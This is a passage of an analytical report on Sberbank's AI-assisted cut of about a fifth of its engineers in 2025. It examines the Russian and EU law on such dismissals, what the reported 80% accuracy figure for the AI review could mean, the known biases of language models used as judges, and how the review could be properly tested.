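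New York State also requires large employers to file advance notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to The National Law Review. Employers may be more careful on an official form than in a press release, and they may also avoid the box because ticking it obliges them to name the technology. The filings are a reason to doubt public claims that AI caused layoffs, but they don't show which claims are false.

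The most useful study of motives is a survey of about 1,000 executives. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do. More than 600 of the executives had made such cuts, while only 2% had made major layoffs because of AI they were actually using, according to 3DTested's *Reported 1,100% surge in AI-driven job cuts in 2025 could be deceptive*. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the smaller one leaves out minor cuts, but the gap is very large. In another survey, by the careers site Resume.org, nearly 60% of respondents said they stressed AI when explaining cuts because people view it more favourably than financial constraints, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*

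*What is really happening to jobs?*, a research summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), concludes that automation may explain some narrow layoffs, but that others seem to come from a wish to free cash for AI or from earlier over-hiring. Sberbank had both reasons to cut. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the consultancy Oxford Economics also suspects some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause is past over-hiring.

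This evidence should make readers only somewhat more suspicious of Gref's account, because most of it is American and concerns claims that AI replaced workers. With those claims, an outsider can at least ask whether any software now does the work. Gref said that AI selected which engineers to cut, so the answer to that question wouldn't test his claim.

### Whether management fixed the 20% in advance

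Management can decide to cut a fifth of its engineers to save money and then use an AI review to choose which ones. In that case cost-cutting explains how many people went, and the review helps explain who they were. Suppose, hypothetically, that a bank wants to cut 200 of its 1,000 engineers, and that 120 names appear on both the managers' list and the AI system's. If the bank uses the system's list, 80 people lose jobs they would have kept under the managers' list, and 80 others keep jobs they would have lost. The review changes the outcome for those 160 people, but the number of cuts stays the same and the bank's saving hardly changes.

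It is unclear from Gref's public statements whether the 20% was a target or a result. The round number and the deadline at the end of the financial year suggest a target, as does the fact that managers at Ecom.tech had been given percentage quotas only months before. Particle.news' account suggests a result. If the system proposed closing particular projects and the bank then removed the posts attached to them, the total would depend on how many projects failed the review. The account's headline also gives the figure as "nearly 20%", which sounds more like a sum than a quota. But Gref could have rounded a result, and the bank could have kept adding projects to the list until it reached the saving it wanted. A target seems somewhat more likely, mainly because large organisations seldom begin a cut of this size without a figure in the budget.

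Internal documents could settle whether this was ordinary cost-cutting, but Sberbank does not appear to have published any. The 2025 budget would show whether management had planned for fewer engineers before the system ran. The order that began the review might state a percentage of engineers to cut. The instructions to the system would show whether it had to rank everyone and name the lowest fifth, or judge each project against a fixed standard that all of them could pass.

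The best evidence would be the system's original dated output and the final list of dismissals. If the system marked 35% of the posts for removal and the bank cut 20%, management probably chose the 20% figure. If it marked 25% and the experts rejected one recommendation in five, the 20% cut could be a result of the review.

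## The objection that managers were at fault, and what labour law requires

When Gref told Putin on 19 November 2025 that Sberbank was cutting the jobs of inefficient employees, Putin objected. "There are no inefficient employees, only employees you have managed poorly," he said, according to The Moscow Times. Particle.news reports that Gref accepted part of the responsibility but doesn't quote him, so he may have admitted a real failure or merely been polite to the president.

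As reported, Putin objected only to the way Gref described the people. He did not oppose the cut, and he had just urged the bank to spend less. But his remark points to a serious argument against judging engineers by their projects:

1. If a project is worth little to the bank, so is the work that engineers do on it, however good it is.
2. Executives approve projects, fund them and decide whether to continue them. Engineers mostly build what managers ask for.
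3. So when a project proves useless, its engineers' low output is evidence about the executives' decisions. It is poor evidence about the engineers' ability.

The invented delivery-tracking service from earlier has 14 staff and was meant to attract 40,000 shops but attracted 1,200. That is about 86 shops per employee against a planned 2,857, a shortfall of 97%. Olga, a senior developer there, finishes her work on time and her code rarely fails, but her shortfall is the same as that of the laziest person on the team, so it doesn't measure how well either of them works.

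Suppose that Marat is one of 50 engineers on a payments app with 10 million users, and his colleagues have to rewrite much of his code. His project has 200,000 users per engineer, which would make him look more than 2,000 times as productive as Olga. An employer that judged engineers by project results would keep Marat and dismiss Olga.

Olga's case supports Putin's point, but Marat's shows that it isn't literally true. Some employees are bad at their jobs and can go unnoticed on a successful project. Putin could reply that a manager hired Marat and failed to train him. But if managers are by definition to blame for every weak employee, the remark no longer helps anyone decide whom to keep.

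The argument can also overstate managers' fault. A bank that funds twenty uncertain projects should expect several to fail, and approving one that failed may have been a reasonable bet. It is harder to excuse a manager who keeps paying for a service years after seeing poor usage figures. Some engineers share the blame, such as a team leader who proposed the project or promised it in half the time it needed.

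Gref's remark about the exponential growth in the number of engineers supports Putin's case, because Gref has run the bank since 2007 and the over-hiring happened under him. He doesn't seem to have said whether any executive lost a job over the closed projects. In September 2026 he told a start-up summit in Moscow that he was not very worried about his own job, because he did not expect AI to replace the head of a company in the next ten years. He added that any leader should worry first about what happens to employees, Lavrentyeva reports.

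### An unnecessary job is different from a poor worker

A bank can cut a job without blaming the person who holds it. If the delivery-tracking service closes, the bank no longer needs Olga as its senior developer, however good she is. Keeping her in that post because her managers made the mistake would only add to its cost. Putin's argument is therefore a good reason to find Olga other work or to pay her properly when she leaves, but not to keep the post.

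Gref made this harder to see by calling both the projects and the employees "inefficient". An inefficient project is one whose results don't justify its cost, but people usually call an employee inefficient for being slow, careless or unskilled. Listeners who hear a chief executive use the word for both in one sentence will naturally assume that people on bad projects were bad at their work. An engineer who left Sberbank that winter might have had to explain the difference to the next employer. If Gref had said that the bank had closed some projects and no longer needed the posts, Putin would have had much less to object to.

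### Reactions to the cuts

Gref mentioned a shock inside the bank, but no dismissed engineer, trade union or employment lawyer seems to have commented publicly on the head-office cuts. A year later, Russian politicians and unions were arguing about AI and dismissals in general.

The labour committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, held a round table on the subject on 30 November 2026. Nina Kuzmina, deputy head of the Federation of Independent Trade Unions, said there that employers do dismiss people because of AI but record the reason as redundancy, mutual agreement or the employee's own wish (Dmitry Litvinov, *Увольнять с работы из-за внедрения ИИ предложили запретить*, 2026). She wants official statistics to count AI as a reason for dismissal, since nobody now knows how many people it affects.

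The committee's chair, Eleonora Kavshar, said that the Labour Code contains no ground for dismissing someone because of AI. She is right, but this gives workers limited protection, because an employer who wants fewer engineers can make them redundant without mentioning AI.

Earlier in November, Kavshar had said that AI would change employees' tasks without causing mass layoffs (Kommersant, 2026, *Госдума оценила риски увольнений*). *Чтобы прогресс не шёл по головам* (Life.ru, 2026) reports a proposal by Kaplan Panesh, a deputy from the nationalist party LDPR, that companies should replace no more than 10% of their staff with AI in any year. This would probably not have stopped Sberbank, because the cap would cover replacing staff with AI, not using AI to choose whom to dismiss. The group's net staff reduction in 2025 was also well below 10%. Employers could just as easily avoid the ban on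 AI dismissals mentioned in the title of Litvinov's article, as long as they can record another reason.

### How an employer can end a contract

Russia's Labour Code distinguishes unnecessary jobs from poor workers much more clearly than Gref did. The table lists the routes an employer in Sberbank's position might use. Under all of them, the employee also receives any wages due and pay for unused holiday.

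| Route | What it requires | Notice | Severance under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (Article 81, part 1, point 2) | The employer cuts the post, has no suitable vacancy that the employee accepts, and respects others' and the employee's priority to stay | Two months, from the employer | One month's average pay, and more if the employee stays out of work |
| Inadequate qualifications (Article 81, part 1, point 3) | A formal assessment finds the employee unqualified for the post, and the employer has no suitable vacancy that the employee accepts | None fixed | None |
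| Agreement (Article 78) | Both sides consent | As agreed | None, unless the contract or agreement provides it |
| Resignation (Article 80) | The employee chooses to leave | Usually two weeks, from the employee | None |

To dismiss an engineer as unqualified, an employer must first formally assess the person's qualifications, using a procedure with its own rules and a commission to carry it out. An AI system's verdict of "inefficient" is not such an assessment, so Sberbank could not lawfully have dismissed an engineer as unqualified on that basis alone.

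Redundancy fits the closure of a project better. The employer removes posts from its staffing table, the official list of positions. Courts generally let the employer decide how many posts it needs, provided the reduction is real. A judge would therefore examine how the employer treated the employee, but would be unlikely to examine whether the AI system was right about a project. The employer must offer the employee every vacant job in the same area that they are qualified and fit to do, including lower-paid ones.

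### Who has priority to stay

Article 179 governs which employees keep their jobs when an employer cuts staff. Those with higher productivity and qualifications have priority. According to a Russian local-government guide, *Преимущественное право на оставление на работе при сокращении численности или штата работников*, personal circumstances count only if employees are equal on both. These circumstances include having two or more dependants, being the family's only earner or having been injured while working for the same employer.

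How much priority to stay helps employees depends on which posts the employer cuts. A legal column in The Moscow Times (2011) described the usual distinction. In a "reduction in force", the employer keeps a position but employs fewer people in it, for example six senior developers instead of ten. In a "staff reduction", it abolishes the position and everyone who holds it must go. Priority to stay doesn't apply then, because there is nobody left to compare.

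The closure of one project in a large bank fits neither of these cases neatly. All the senior developers on the project may lose their posts while hundreds of others keep the same title elsewhere in the bank. It is then unclear whether the bank should compare the people on the closed project only with one another or with all of its senior developers. Russian courts have applied Article 179 inconsistently, including on this question, according to *Проблемы непоследовательности судебного правотворчества на примере определения преимущественного права оставления на работе*, an article in the RUDN University repository.

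An AI review could be useful evidence, because Article 179 calls for a comparison of productivity. But it would have to compare people who do similar work. A score based on the success of their projects would favour Marat over Olga for reasons unrelated to how either of them works.

### Notice, severance and the deadline of 1 January

Under Article 180, the employer must give each employee individual written notice, and have them sign for it, at least two months before a redundancy. If the employee agrees in writing to leave sooner, the employer must pay their average earnings for the rest of the notice period.

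This rule helps to date the cut, because Gref's deadline was only six weeks after his announcement. Anyone given notice on the day of his speech could not have left through ordinary redundancy until the second half of January. To meet the deadline that way, the bank had to give the last notices by about the end of October. So either most of the people affected already knew when Gref spoke to Putin, or many left early with compensation or by agreement. The headcount figures are also consistent with an early start.

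If a redundancy is large enough to count as a mass dismissal, the employer must give the trade union and the state employment service a longer notice period of three months. One general threshold is 500 people in 90 days, although industry agreements can set others. A cut of several thousand engineers might well have exceeded the 500-person threshold. If so, the employment service should have a notification from Sberbank.

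Severance under Article 178 starts at one month's average pay. If the dismissed employee is still looking for work after a month, the employer also pays for the second month, or for the part of it before a new job begins. The employment service can award a third month in exceptional cases. The employer can replace these later payments with a lump sum of two months' earnings.

Departure by agreement under Article 78 avoids nearly all of this. The employer and employee can end the contract at any time and on any terms they both accept. The employer needs no reason and doesn't have to look for vacancies or compare employees. The employee can benefit if the payment is generous, but anyone who later wants to undo the agreement will usually have to show that their consent was not genuine.

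During earlier layoffs at Sberbank's subsidiary Ecom.tech, a department head said that staff were receiving offers to leave by mutual agreement, Charter 97 reported. Sberbank does not appear to have disclosed which legal routes it used for the bank's own engineers.

### Decisions based only on automated processing

Article 16 of Russia's personal data law, No. 152-FZ, bars decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal consequences for a person or otherwise affect the person's rights and legitimate interests. Dismissal has such consequences. These decisions are allowed only if the person has consented in writing, or if a federal law permits them and provides safeguards. Whoever makes such a decision must explain how the process works and what may follow from it, give the person a chance to object, and consider any objection and report the result within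 30 days.

Article 86 of the Labour Code is stricter. It bars employers from relying on personal data obtained solely through automated processing when they make decisions that affect an employee's interests, and it makes no exception for consent.

Both rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Gref said that human experts checked the system's assessments, and if they reviewed each case properly, the bank's decisions did not rest on automated processing alone. A dismissed engineer would have a much better argument that the rules applied if the experts checked only a sample and a manager then signed a long list without reading it. But neither article specifies how much a person has to do before a decision is no longer solely automated, and an employer can always cite a signature as evidence of human involvement.

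Russia has since passed an AI law, No. 243-FZ, but it would not have changed much. According to *Закон об ИИ вступил в силу, но россияне ничего не заметили* (RuNews24.ru, 2026), the law covers only large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other tools, and many of its provisions start in March 2027. Kavshar said it does not regulate labour relations.

### What the rules would mean for Olga

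*This example is invented, and Sberbank may have handled its own cases differently.*

Suppose the AI review recommends closing the delivery-tracking service, an expert agrees, and the bank cuts Olga's post. She signs for a written notice of redundancy on 20 October, so the bank cannot dismiss her before late December. Until then it must keep offering her suitable vacancies. If the team that runs the shop dashboard needs a senior developer, the bank has to offer her that post or explain to a court why she could not do it.

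Olga would earn 600,000 roubles during her notice and receive 300,000 in severance, 900,000 in all. If she were still unemployed two months after leaving, the total would reach 1.2 million. The bank might offer her 900,000 to sign an agreement and leave at once. She would get the same money sooner and have two more months to find a job, but she would give up the later payment, the offers of vacancies and most of her chance to contest the decision.

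If Olga refuses and the bank makes her redundant, she has one month from receiving the dismissal order to sue for reinstatement. The bank must prove that it followed the procedure. Her best argument is probably that the bank kept less productive senior developers on other teams. The bank would answer that it abolished her whole team and had no one there to compare her with. The outcome might depend on how the judge reads Article 179.

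She could also invoke Article 16 and ask whether a person had decided her case, but she may not know to ask. Her dismissal order would cite staff reduction as the ground and need not mention the AI system. Kuzmina complained about this gap in the records.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to evaluate workers' performance or to decide on promotions and dismissals. An employer must assign competent people to oversee such a system, and must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it, so an employee in Berlin would learn about a review like Sberbank's before it began. Workers who are significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

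But she would have to wait for these rights. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. Whether the system counts as high-risk might also depend on how the review was designed. A tool that only compared projects' budgets with their results could fall outside the high-risk category, while one that picked out individual employees would almost certainly fall within it.

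EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, much as Article 16 does in Russia. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even if the lender formally makes the loan decision. On that reasoning, an employer in the EU could not make an automated list of dismissals lawful just by having a manager sign it.

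## How accurate an AI review of engineers can be

The only public figure for the accuracy of Sberbank's AI review comes from Gref, who reportedly gave it to journalists in November 2025. He said that human experts had checked the system's assessments and found more than 80% of them accurate. At that overall accuracy, the system could have been wrong about one in five, or even half, of the people it marked as inefficient.

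### The source of the figure

Only Particle.news seems to report the 80% accuracy figure, and it paraphrases Gref instead of quoting him. Neither The Moscow Times's quotes from his exchange with Putin at AI Journey nor www1.ru's account of his November and February remarks includes an accuracy figure. Particle.news is an aggregator, so a first-hand Russian report of the remark probably exists.

Gref's exact words could matter a good deal because Russian speakers often use one word, *tochnost*, for both accuracy and precision, even in machine learning textbooks. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, favourable and unfavourable, that are right, while precision is the share of people flagged as inefficient who really are inefficient.

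Nobody has reported how many assessments the experts checked or how they chose them. If they looked only at people the system had flagged, the 80% is probably the system's precision. The standard they applied is also unknown. They might have counted an assessment as accurate if they confirmed that a project had overspent, or only if they agreed that the bank should close it. It is unclear whether the experts formed their own opinions before seeing the system's.

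### What 80% could mean for 1,000 engineers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank uses an AI system to review 1,000 engineers, 200 of whom are inefficient. The system classifies 80% of each group correctly, so it flags 160 of the 200 inefficient engineers and 160 of the 800 efficient ones. Its accuracy is therefore 80%, but half of the 320 engineers it flags are efficient, so its precision is 50%.

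The table compares this system with four others that could review the same 1,000 people.

| System | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 80% of each group | 160 | 160 | 80% | 50% |
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 80% | – |
| Must flag 200, with 80% accuracy | 100 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| Must flag 200, drawn by lot | 40 | 160 | 68% | 20% |
| Must flag 200, with 80% precision | 160 | 40 | 92% | 80% |

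A system that flags nobody is as accurate as the first one, because most engineers are efficient and it is right about all the efficient ones. It would be useless for a review, so an accuracy figure alone doesn't show that a system is useful.

The rows with 200 flags are closest to Sberbank's case if the 20% was a target. When the number of flags is fixed, each efficient engineer flagged by mistake takes the place of an inefficient one, so mistakes come in pairs. At 80% accuracy, there would be 200 mistakes, 100 of them efficient engineers wrongly flagged. Choosing engineers at random would be 68% accurate, so 80% is only 12 percentage points better than chance.

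Precision also falls if there are fewer inefficient engineers to find. Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a researcher at Stanford University, said in November 2024 that 9.5% of the more than 50,000 engineers in his data did virtually nothing. He based this on a model that rates the code they submit, so the estimate may include people who mostly do other work. If 95 of the 1,000 engineers were inefficient, a system that correctly classified about 80% of both the inefficient and the efficient engineers would flag 76 inefficient engineers and 181 efficient ones, so about seven in ten of those flagged would be efficient.

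Old staff figures give a rough estimate that Sberbank cut between 5,000 and 9,600 engineers. At a precision of 50%, the system would have misjudged 2,500 to 4,800 of them, and at 80%, 1,000 to 1,920. Both ranges assume that the system flagged everyone who left and that nobody corrected it. If the experts read every case and removed those they disagreed with, the 80% applies to the system's initial list, and the final list was more accurate. If they checked a sample to see whether the system was good enough to use, most of its mistakes would have stayed on the list.

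Sberbank could resolve most of the uncertainty about the review's accuracy by publishing four counts: how many flagged people the experts confirmed, how many they cleared, and the same two counts for people the system had not flagged. It would also have to say whether the experts assessed people or projects, because a mistake about a project affects everyone on it. If a system recommends closing ten projects with 14 people each and is wrong about two, 28 people are on the list because of two errors, and checking their individual work would not reveal either one.

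### Gref's lower figure for AI agents in general

Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, said at the GigaConf technology conference on 23 September 2026, ten months after the announcement, that a year earlier nobody could seriously have discussed trusting AI agents with complex tasks, because their accuracy was at best 55%. He was talking about agent systems in general, not the staff review, but the review was probably under way in September 2025, the time he was describing.

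The two figures may both be right, because they probably measure different things. An agent completing a task can fail at any step. If it gets each of four steps right 86% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only 55% of the time (0.86⁴), assuming that its errors are independent and that any error spoils the result. To complete more than 80% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 95% of the time. A verdict on an employee may have only two possible values, so a system can reach the right one even if it misreads half the file.

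This way of reconciling the figures doesn't help Gref much. If an agent reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, a manager can't rely on its explanation, and an engineer who disputes the verdict would be arguing against a faulty account of the work.

At GigaConf, Gref said that agents were by then reliable at carrying out tasks, but that it was still "a big question" how far a company could trust them with complex ones. He also said that large models had already surpassed the best experts in finance but were not yet as dependable as the conventional software the bank had built over decades. Deciding whether a software team deserves its budget is surely a complex task, so Gref's account implies that the 2025 system needed close human checking. That makes it all the more important how the experts checked its work.

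### Why engineers' output is hard to measure

To measure how accurate an AI review is, you have to know which engineers are actually inefficient. Unlike a loan, which is either repaid or not, an engineer's work has no clear outcome to check the review against. There are only records of activity, which can be badly misleading.

At most large companies, for example, a second engineer reviews each code change before it goes live. Suppose Timur writes 500 lines in three days, and Irina spends two hours reading them and finds a bug that would charge some customers twice. The log shows 500 lines for Timur and one comment for Irina. If she does this every day, she may be the most valuable person on the team and still have one of the lowest line counts. A system could count her reviews too, but someone who approves every change without reading it would get the same credit.

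Maintenance is hard to assess for a different reason. An engineer who looks after an old payments system may change 300 lines in a year, during which the system never fails, but one who does nothing useful may leave the same record. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to estimate how often the system would have failed without the work, which nobody observes. Good maintenance can even make an engineer's net line count negative, as when 200 clear lines replace 2,000 tangled ones.

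Engineers also build most things together. If eight people deliver a mobile app, its revenue comes from their joint work, and any division of it among them depends on a rule that somebody chose. Even a precise measure of each person's speed would not show how much each contributed, because one person often causes another's delay.

Measures of people's work become less accurate once those people know about them. An engineer can split one change into five if the employer counts changes, or write tests that never fail if it counts tests. This was probably a minor problem for the 2025 review, if the engineers didn't know what the system would look at. It would be a bigger problem in any second round, because everybody who stayed had a year's notice that software might be reading their records, and Gref said in February 2026 that the bank needed in principle to keep cutting.

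Employers are now also tempted to measure how much engineers use AI coding tools. *Goldman Sachs' tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn't useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that Google has begun to consider AI use when evaluating some software engineers, though managers may ignore it. Marco Argenti, the technology chief at Goldman Sachs, can see how much each of his 12,000 engineers uses AI, but doesn't think the information helps. "It would be like looking at only one player on the field," he said. One person's increased activity won't produce results if the team doesn't work together.

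Argenti instead watches how quickly a team turns an idea into a working feature. When a team becomes more productive, he said, its backlog of unfinished work suddenly starts to shrink. This measure reflects the value of Irina's reviews, since a team that ships faulty code soon has to stop and repair it. But a team can still look fast by choosing easy features or quickly building something no customer wants, so measuring speed would not have exposed the useless projects Gref complained about.

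Argenti's approach also can't identify individual engineers, which is a weakness if an employer wants to dismiss some of them. But he may well be right that the team is the smallest unit anyone can measure properly. An AI review that compared whole projects and left the choice of people to a separate process would be more reliable than one that scored each engineer.

### How well language models judge other people's work

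There is good evidence that a language model can agree with human experts more than 80% of the time. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, made the same choice as the experts in 85% of the cases where neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. On this kind of task, a figure of 80% could therefore mean that the model judges about as well as a person.

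In the same experiments, GPT-4 picked the same answer only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers. They also padded some answers by adding a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, wrongly preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

Models have improved a lot since 2023, so these percentages don't apply to a system from 2025. Such a system may still favor padded text, though less strongly, and this would matter in a staff review because some teams write long progress reports with little content. Sberbank's system also had a harder task than GPT-4 did. It had to read months of records instead of two short answers, and an engineer's file seldom contains everything needed to judge their work.

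Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models also favoured their own writing when they judged job applicants. They simulated hiring in 24 occupations, using the same language model to screen CVs and write some of them. Candidates whose CV came from that model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who had written their own. Sberbank develops a family of language models called GigaChat and may well have used them for the review, though Gref didn't say so. If it did, teams that had used GigaChat to write their plans and reports may have had an undeserved advantage. The effect would probably be smaller than in the hiring study, because writing style can't change the numbers in budgets and usage logs.

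These results are hard to reconcile with Gref's claim to Sberbank's investors in November 2026 that AI is more rational because it decides independently. A model can favour long reports, the first item on a list or text that resembles its own.

### Automated appraisal of programmers

A tool built to measure one well-defined thing can do better than a general language model. In *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how experienced programmers would rate changes in code. Its estimates of how long the coding should have taken had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' estimates, where 1 is a perfect match.

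A correlation of 0.82 is high, but not enough to pick out individuals safely. Suppose a model's scores for 1,000 engineers correlate this well with experts' scores, and both sets follow a bell curve. If an employer flags the 200 engineers the model scores lowest, about 133 of them will also be in the experts' lowest 200. The list's accuracy would be 87% and its precision 66%, so a system could meet Gref's "over 80%" and still be wrong about a third of the people it flagged.

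The real tool might do better than this for a person with a long record, because errors on single changes partly cancel out over hundreds of changes, unless the model always undervalues the same kind of work. The model also predicts effort, not value, so it could correctly estimate that a feature took an engineer three months of hard work even if nobody uses it.

This study is probably the closest to what Sberbank needed, but it is of little use in judging how accurate the bank's review was. Nobody outside the bank knows whether its agents looked at code at all, and a review based on budgets and project plans would have quite different errors.

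Asking engineers how productive they are may not avoid the problem. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, with 16 developers who had long experience of the software they were working on. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

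The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, which are far weaker than today's, and to a small group of engineers who already knew their code very well. The more durable finding is that these experienced engineers misjudged whether their own work had become faster or slower, even days or weeks after doing it. An outside expert who reads a summary of somebody else's year has even less information to judge from.

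Human appraisals are poor evidence too. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers by their bosses, peers and subordinates. Raters' habits, such as being generous or harsh, accounted for 53% to 62% of the variation in the ratings, while the managers' performance accounted for only 21% to 25%.

The experts' verdicts were therefore an unreliable standard for judging the system, so its true accuracy could be higher or lower than 80%. The managers' lists that the bank might have used instead would also have contained many errors. An AI review with a precision of 66% could be fairer than those lists, although some engineers would still lose their jobs by mistake.

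### How a machine's verdict can sway the people who check it

Experts tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. With no recommendations or unbiased ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people followed them up to about 90% of the time.

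The participants had less at stake than Sberbank's experts and were choosing between similarly qualified candidates, so they had little reason to reject the AI's recommendations. An expert who knows the project may resist a bad recommendation much more firmly. But Sberbank's experts may also have had hundreds of cases to read and an employer that wanted the cut finished by the new year.

Measuring an AI system's accuracy by how often experts agree with it can overstate that accuracy if the experts accept some of its assessments without checking them. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time. The experts carefully check half of its assessments and always reach the correct answer, but they are busy and accept the other half on trust. They will agree with 60% of the assessments they checked and all of the rest, which makes 80% overall. The bank could report 80% accuracy in good faith, even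 though the system was wrong 40% of the time, twice the error rate that figure implies.

The 80% figure could also understate the system's accuracy. If the experts came from the departments under review, they might have rejected sound recommendations to protect their colleagues.

### A test that could settle the question

The best test would start with a random sample that includes people the system had not flagged. Suppose the bank reviewed 30,000 employees and the system flagged 6,000. The bank could draw 400 people at random from the flagged group and 400 from the rest. If it sampled only flagged employees, it could calculate the system's precision but could not tell how many inefficient people the system had missed, or whether the experts would call unflagged staff inefficient just as often.

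Two experts then rate each person separately. They should come from outside the person's department and should not know the system's verdict, the other expert's opinion or the proportion of flagged people in the sample. They also need to see the original records and talk to the team. If they read only the file that the AI agents compiled, they will miss anything it leaves out. A third expert settles any disagreements.

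The bank has to define "inefficient" in writing before anybody sees the results. It should ask separately whether the project is worth continuing, whether the bank needs the post, and whether the person does the job well, since the answers could differ for the same engineer. The bank should also report how often the first two experts agreed, because if they agree on only 75% of cases, nobody should expect the system to reach 95%.

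If the experts confirmed 320 of the 400 flagged cases and found 20 inefficient people among the 400 unflagged ones, the system's precision would be 80%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Flagged people make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the staff, so the results need to be weighted to estimate accuracy across the whole staff. The weighted results would mean that the system flagged 4,800 people correctly and 1,200 wrongly and missed about 1,200, for an accuracy of 92%. Averaging the two halves without weighting would give a misleading 87.5%.

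The bank would also need to break the errors down by role. For example, the system might flag 1,000 engineers, of whom 900 build new products and 100 maintain old systems. If it is right about 765 of the first group and 40 of the second, its overall precision is 80.5%, which would count as "over 80%", but it is wrong about 60% of the maintenance engineers. A sample of 400 might include only 40 of them, so the bank should draw extra cases from the smaller roles. With 100 cases from each role, it could estimate a role's error rate to within about ten percentage points.

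To find out whether the AI review was an improvement, the bank could ask managers to make their own lists for the same 800 people and have the experts score both. It could also keep a random tenth of the projects marked for closure running for another year to see whether any recovered. This would be expensive, but it would give the bank actual outcomes to compare with the forecasts, as loan repayments do in lending.

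Most of the test would still be possible for the 2025 review if Sberbank has kept the system's dated output and the records the system read. The experts couldn't talk to everyone who has left, and if an account ended suddenly, they might guess that its owner had lost the job. The bank could hide who had left by ending every record at the date of the review.

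## What happened at Sberbank after the cuts

Sberbank's profit rose in 2026, and the bank says it developed much more software than the year before. Neither result shows that cutting engineers helped, because most of the extra profit came from lending and the bank has not said how it measures software development. AI probably had not taken over the dismissed engineers' work when they left, since generative AI became part of nearly every Sberbank engineer's job only over the following year. AI may since have reduced the number of engineers the bank needs.

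### The pause

In February 2026 Gref told the public administration congress that the cut had shocked people at the bank. He said Sberbank had stopped for the time being, but "in principle, we need to move on", www1.ru reported. In context, he almost certainly meant that the bank would have to cut more jobs. He gave no date or number for a second round, and he didn't say that the shock had caused the pause. The bank may have paused because it had reached its 20%.

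He didn't describe the shock either. If it led other engineers to resign, Sberbank could have lost people it wanted to keep, because the engineers who find new jobs most easily are often the ones a bank values most. Sberbank does not appear to have published resignation figures for its engineers.

The group kept shrinking during the pause, but more slowly. It had about 289,700 employees on 31 March 2026, some 2,100 fewer than at the start of the year, according to Интерфакс's *Сбер сократил 65% позиций кураторов отделений в регионах за счет внедрения ИИ* (2026). In 2025 it had lost an average of about 4,100 per quarter. The slower decline is consistent with a pause in head-office cuts while ordinary departures and branch closures continued. It is also consistent with a small, unannounced second round of cuts, since the total doesn't separate engineers from other employees.

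### The 65% cut in regional managers

On 19 June 2026 Gref told a forum at SberUniversity, the bank's corporate university, that AI had allowed the bank to cut its "managerial staff" by 65% and save a gigantic amount. The press service then explained that he meant regional managers who oversee branches, and said most of them had moved to new roles in the company.

Gref credited an "intelligent management system" that analyses the bank's data in real time for anything unusual. When it finds a problem, it gives the responsible manager a task for the following week, or for the next day if it's urgent. If the manager doesn't fix the problem, the system reports it to a more senior manager, and so on up. For example, if waiting times at one branch double, the system can now notice this, tell the branch to act and check that it has, all of which a regional manager used to have to do.

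AI replaced the managers, at least for the routine part of their work. Gref did not say that AI chose which managers would lose their positions. He did say that AI helped choose what and whom to cut in 2025, and that the bank closed the projects those people had worked on.

Gref's evidence that the system does the job well is a story about one senior manager who refused to adopt it, saying no machine could compete with him. The bank agreed to run the system alongside him for six months. After three months, Gref said, the manager admitted he had no chance of competing, and he later took the system with him into government service. Gref also said that operational errors had fallen to about a quarter of their former number, but he gave no dates or totals, and the bank was automating a lot of other work that could also have reduced errors.

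The bank didn't say how many managers the 65% covered or when it cut their positions. It may have cut some before 2026, so the announcement doesn't show that the pause had ended. It does give a reason to be careful with Gref's percentages, because "managerial staff" turned out to mean one kind of regional manager, much as "our staff" in February had probably meant engineers.

### New businesses for the people AI frees

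At the Moscow start-up summit on 29 September 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, Gref, said he was spending a lot of time thinking up new businesses to employ those "freed up in banking". Lavrentyeva reports that he mentioned the roughly 200,000 people in the bank's network. He was therefore probably thinking more of branch staff than of programmers. He did not name any businesses or say how many jobs they would create.

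Six weeks later, Sberbank presented its strategy for 2027–2029. Gref said the bank would leave businesses that don't become profitable in the medium term and would subsidise only those it considers strategic. This is compatible with his plan to create new businesses for former bank staff, but may make it harder to carry out. New businesses usually lose money at first, so these would have to become profitable in the medium term or count as strategic. Closing old businesses could also put more people out of work for reasons unrelated to AI.

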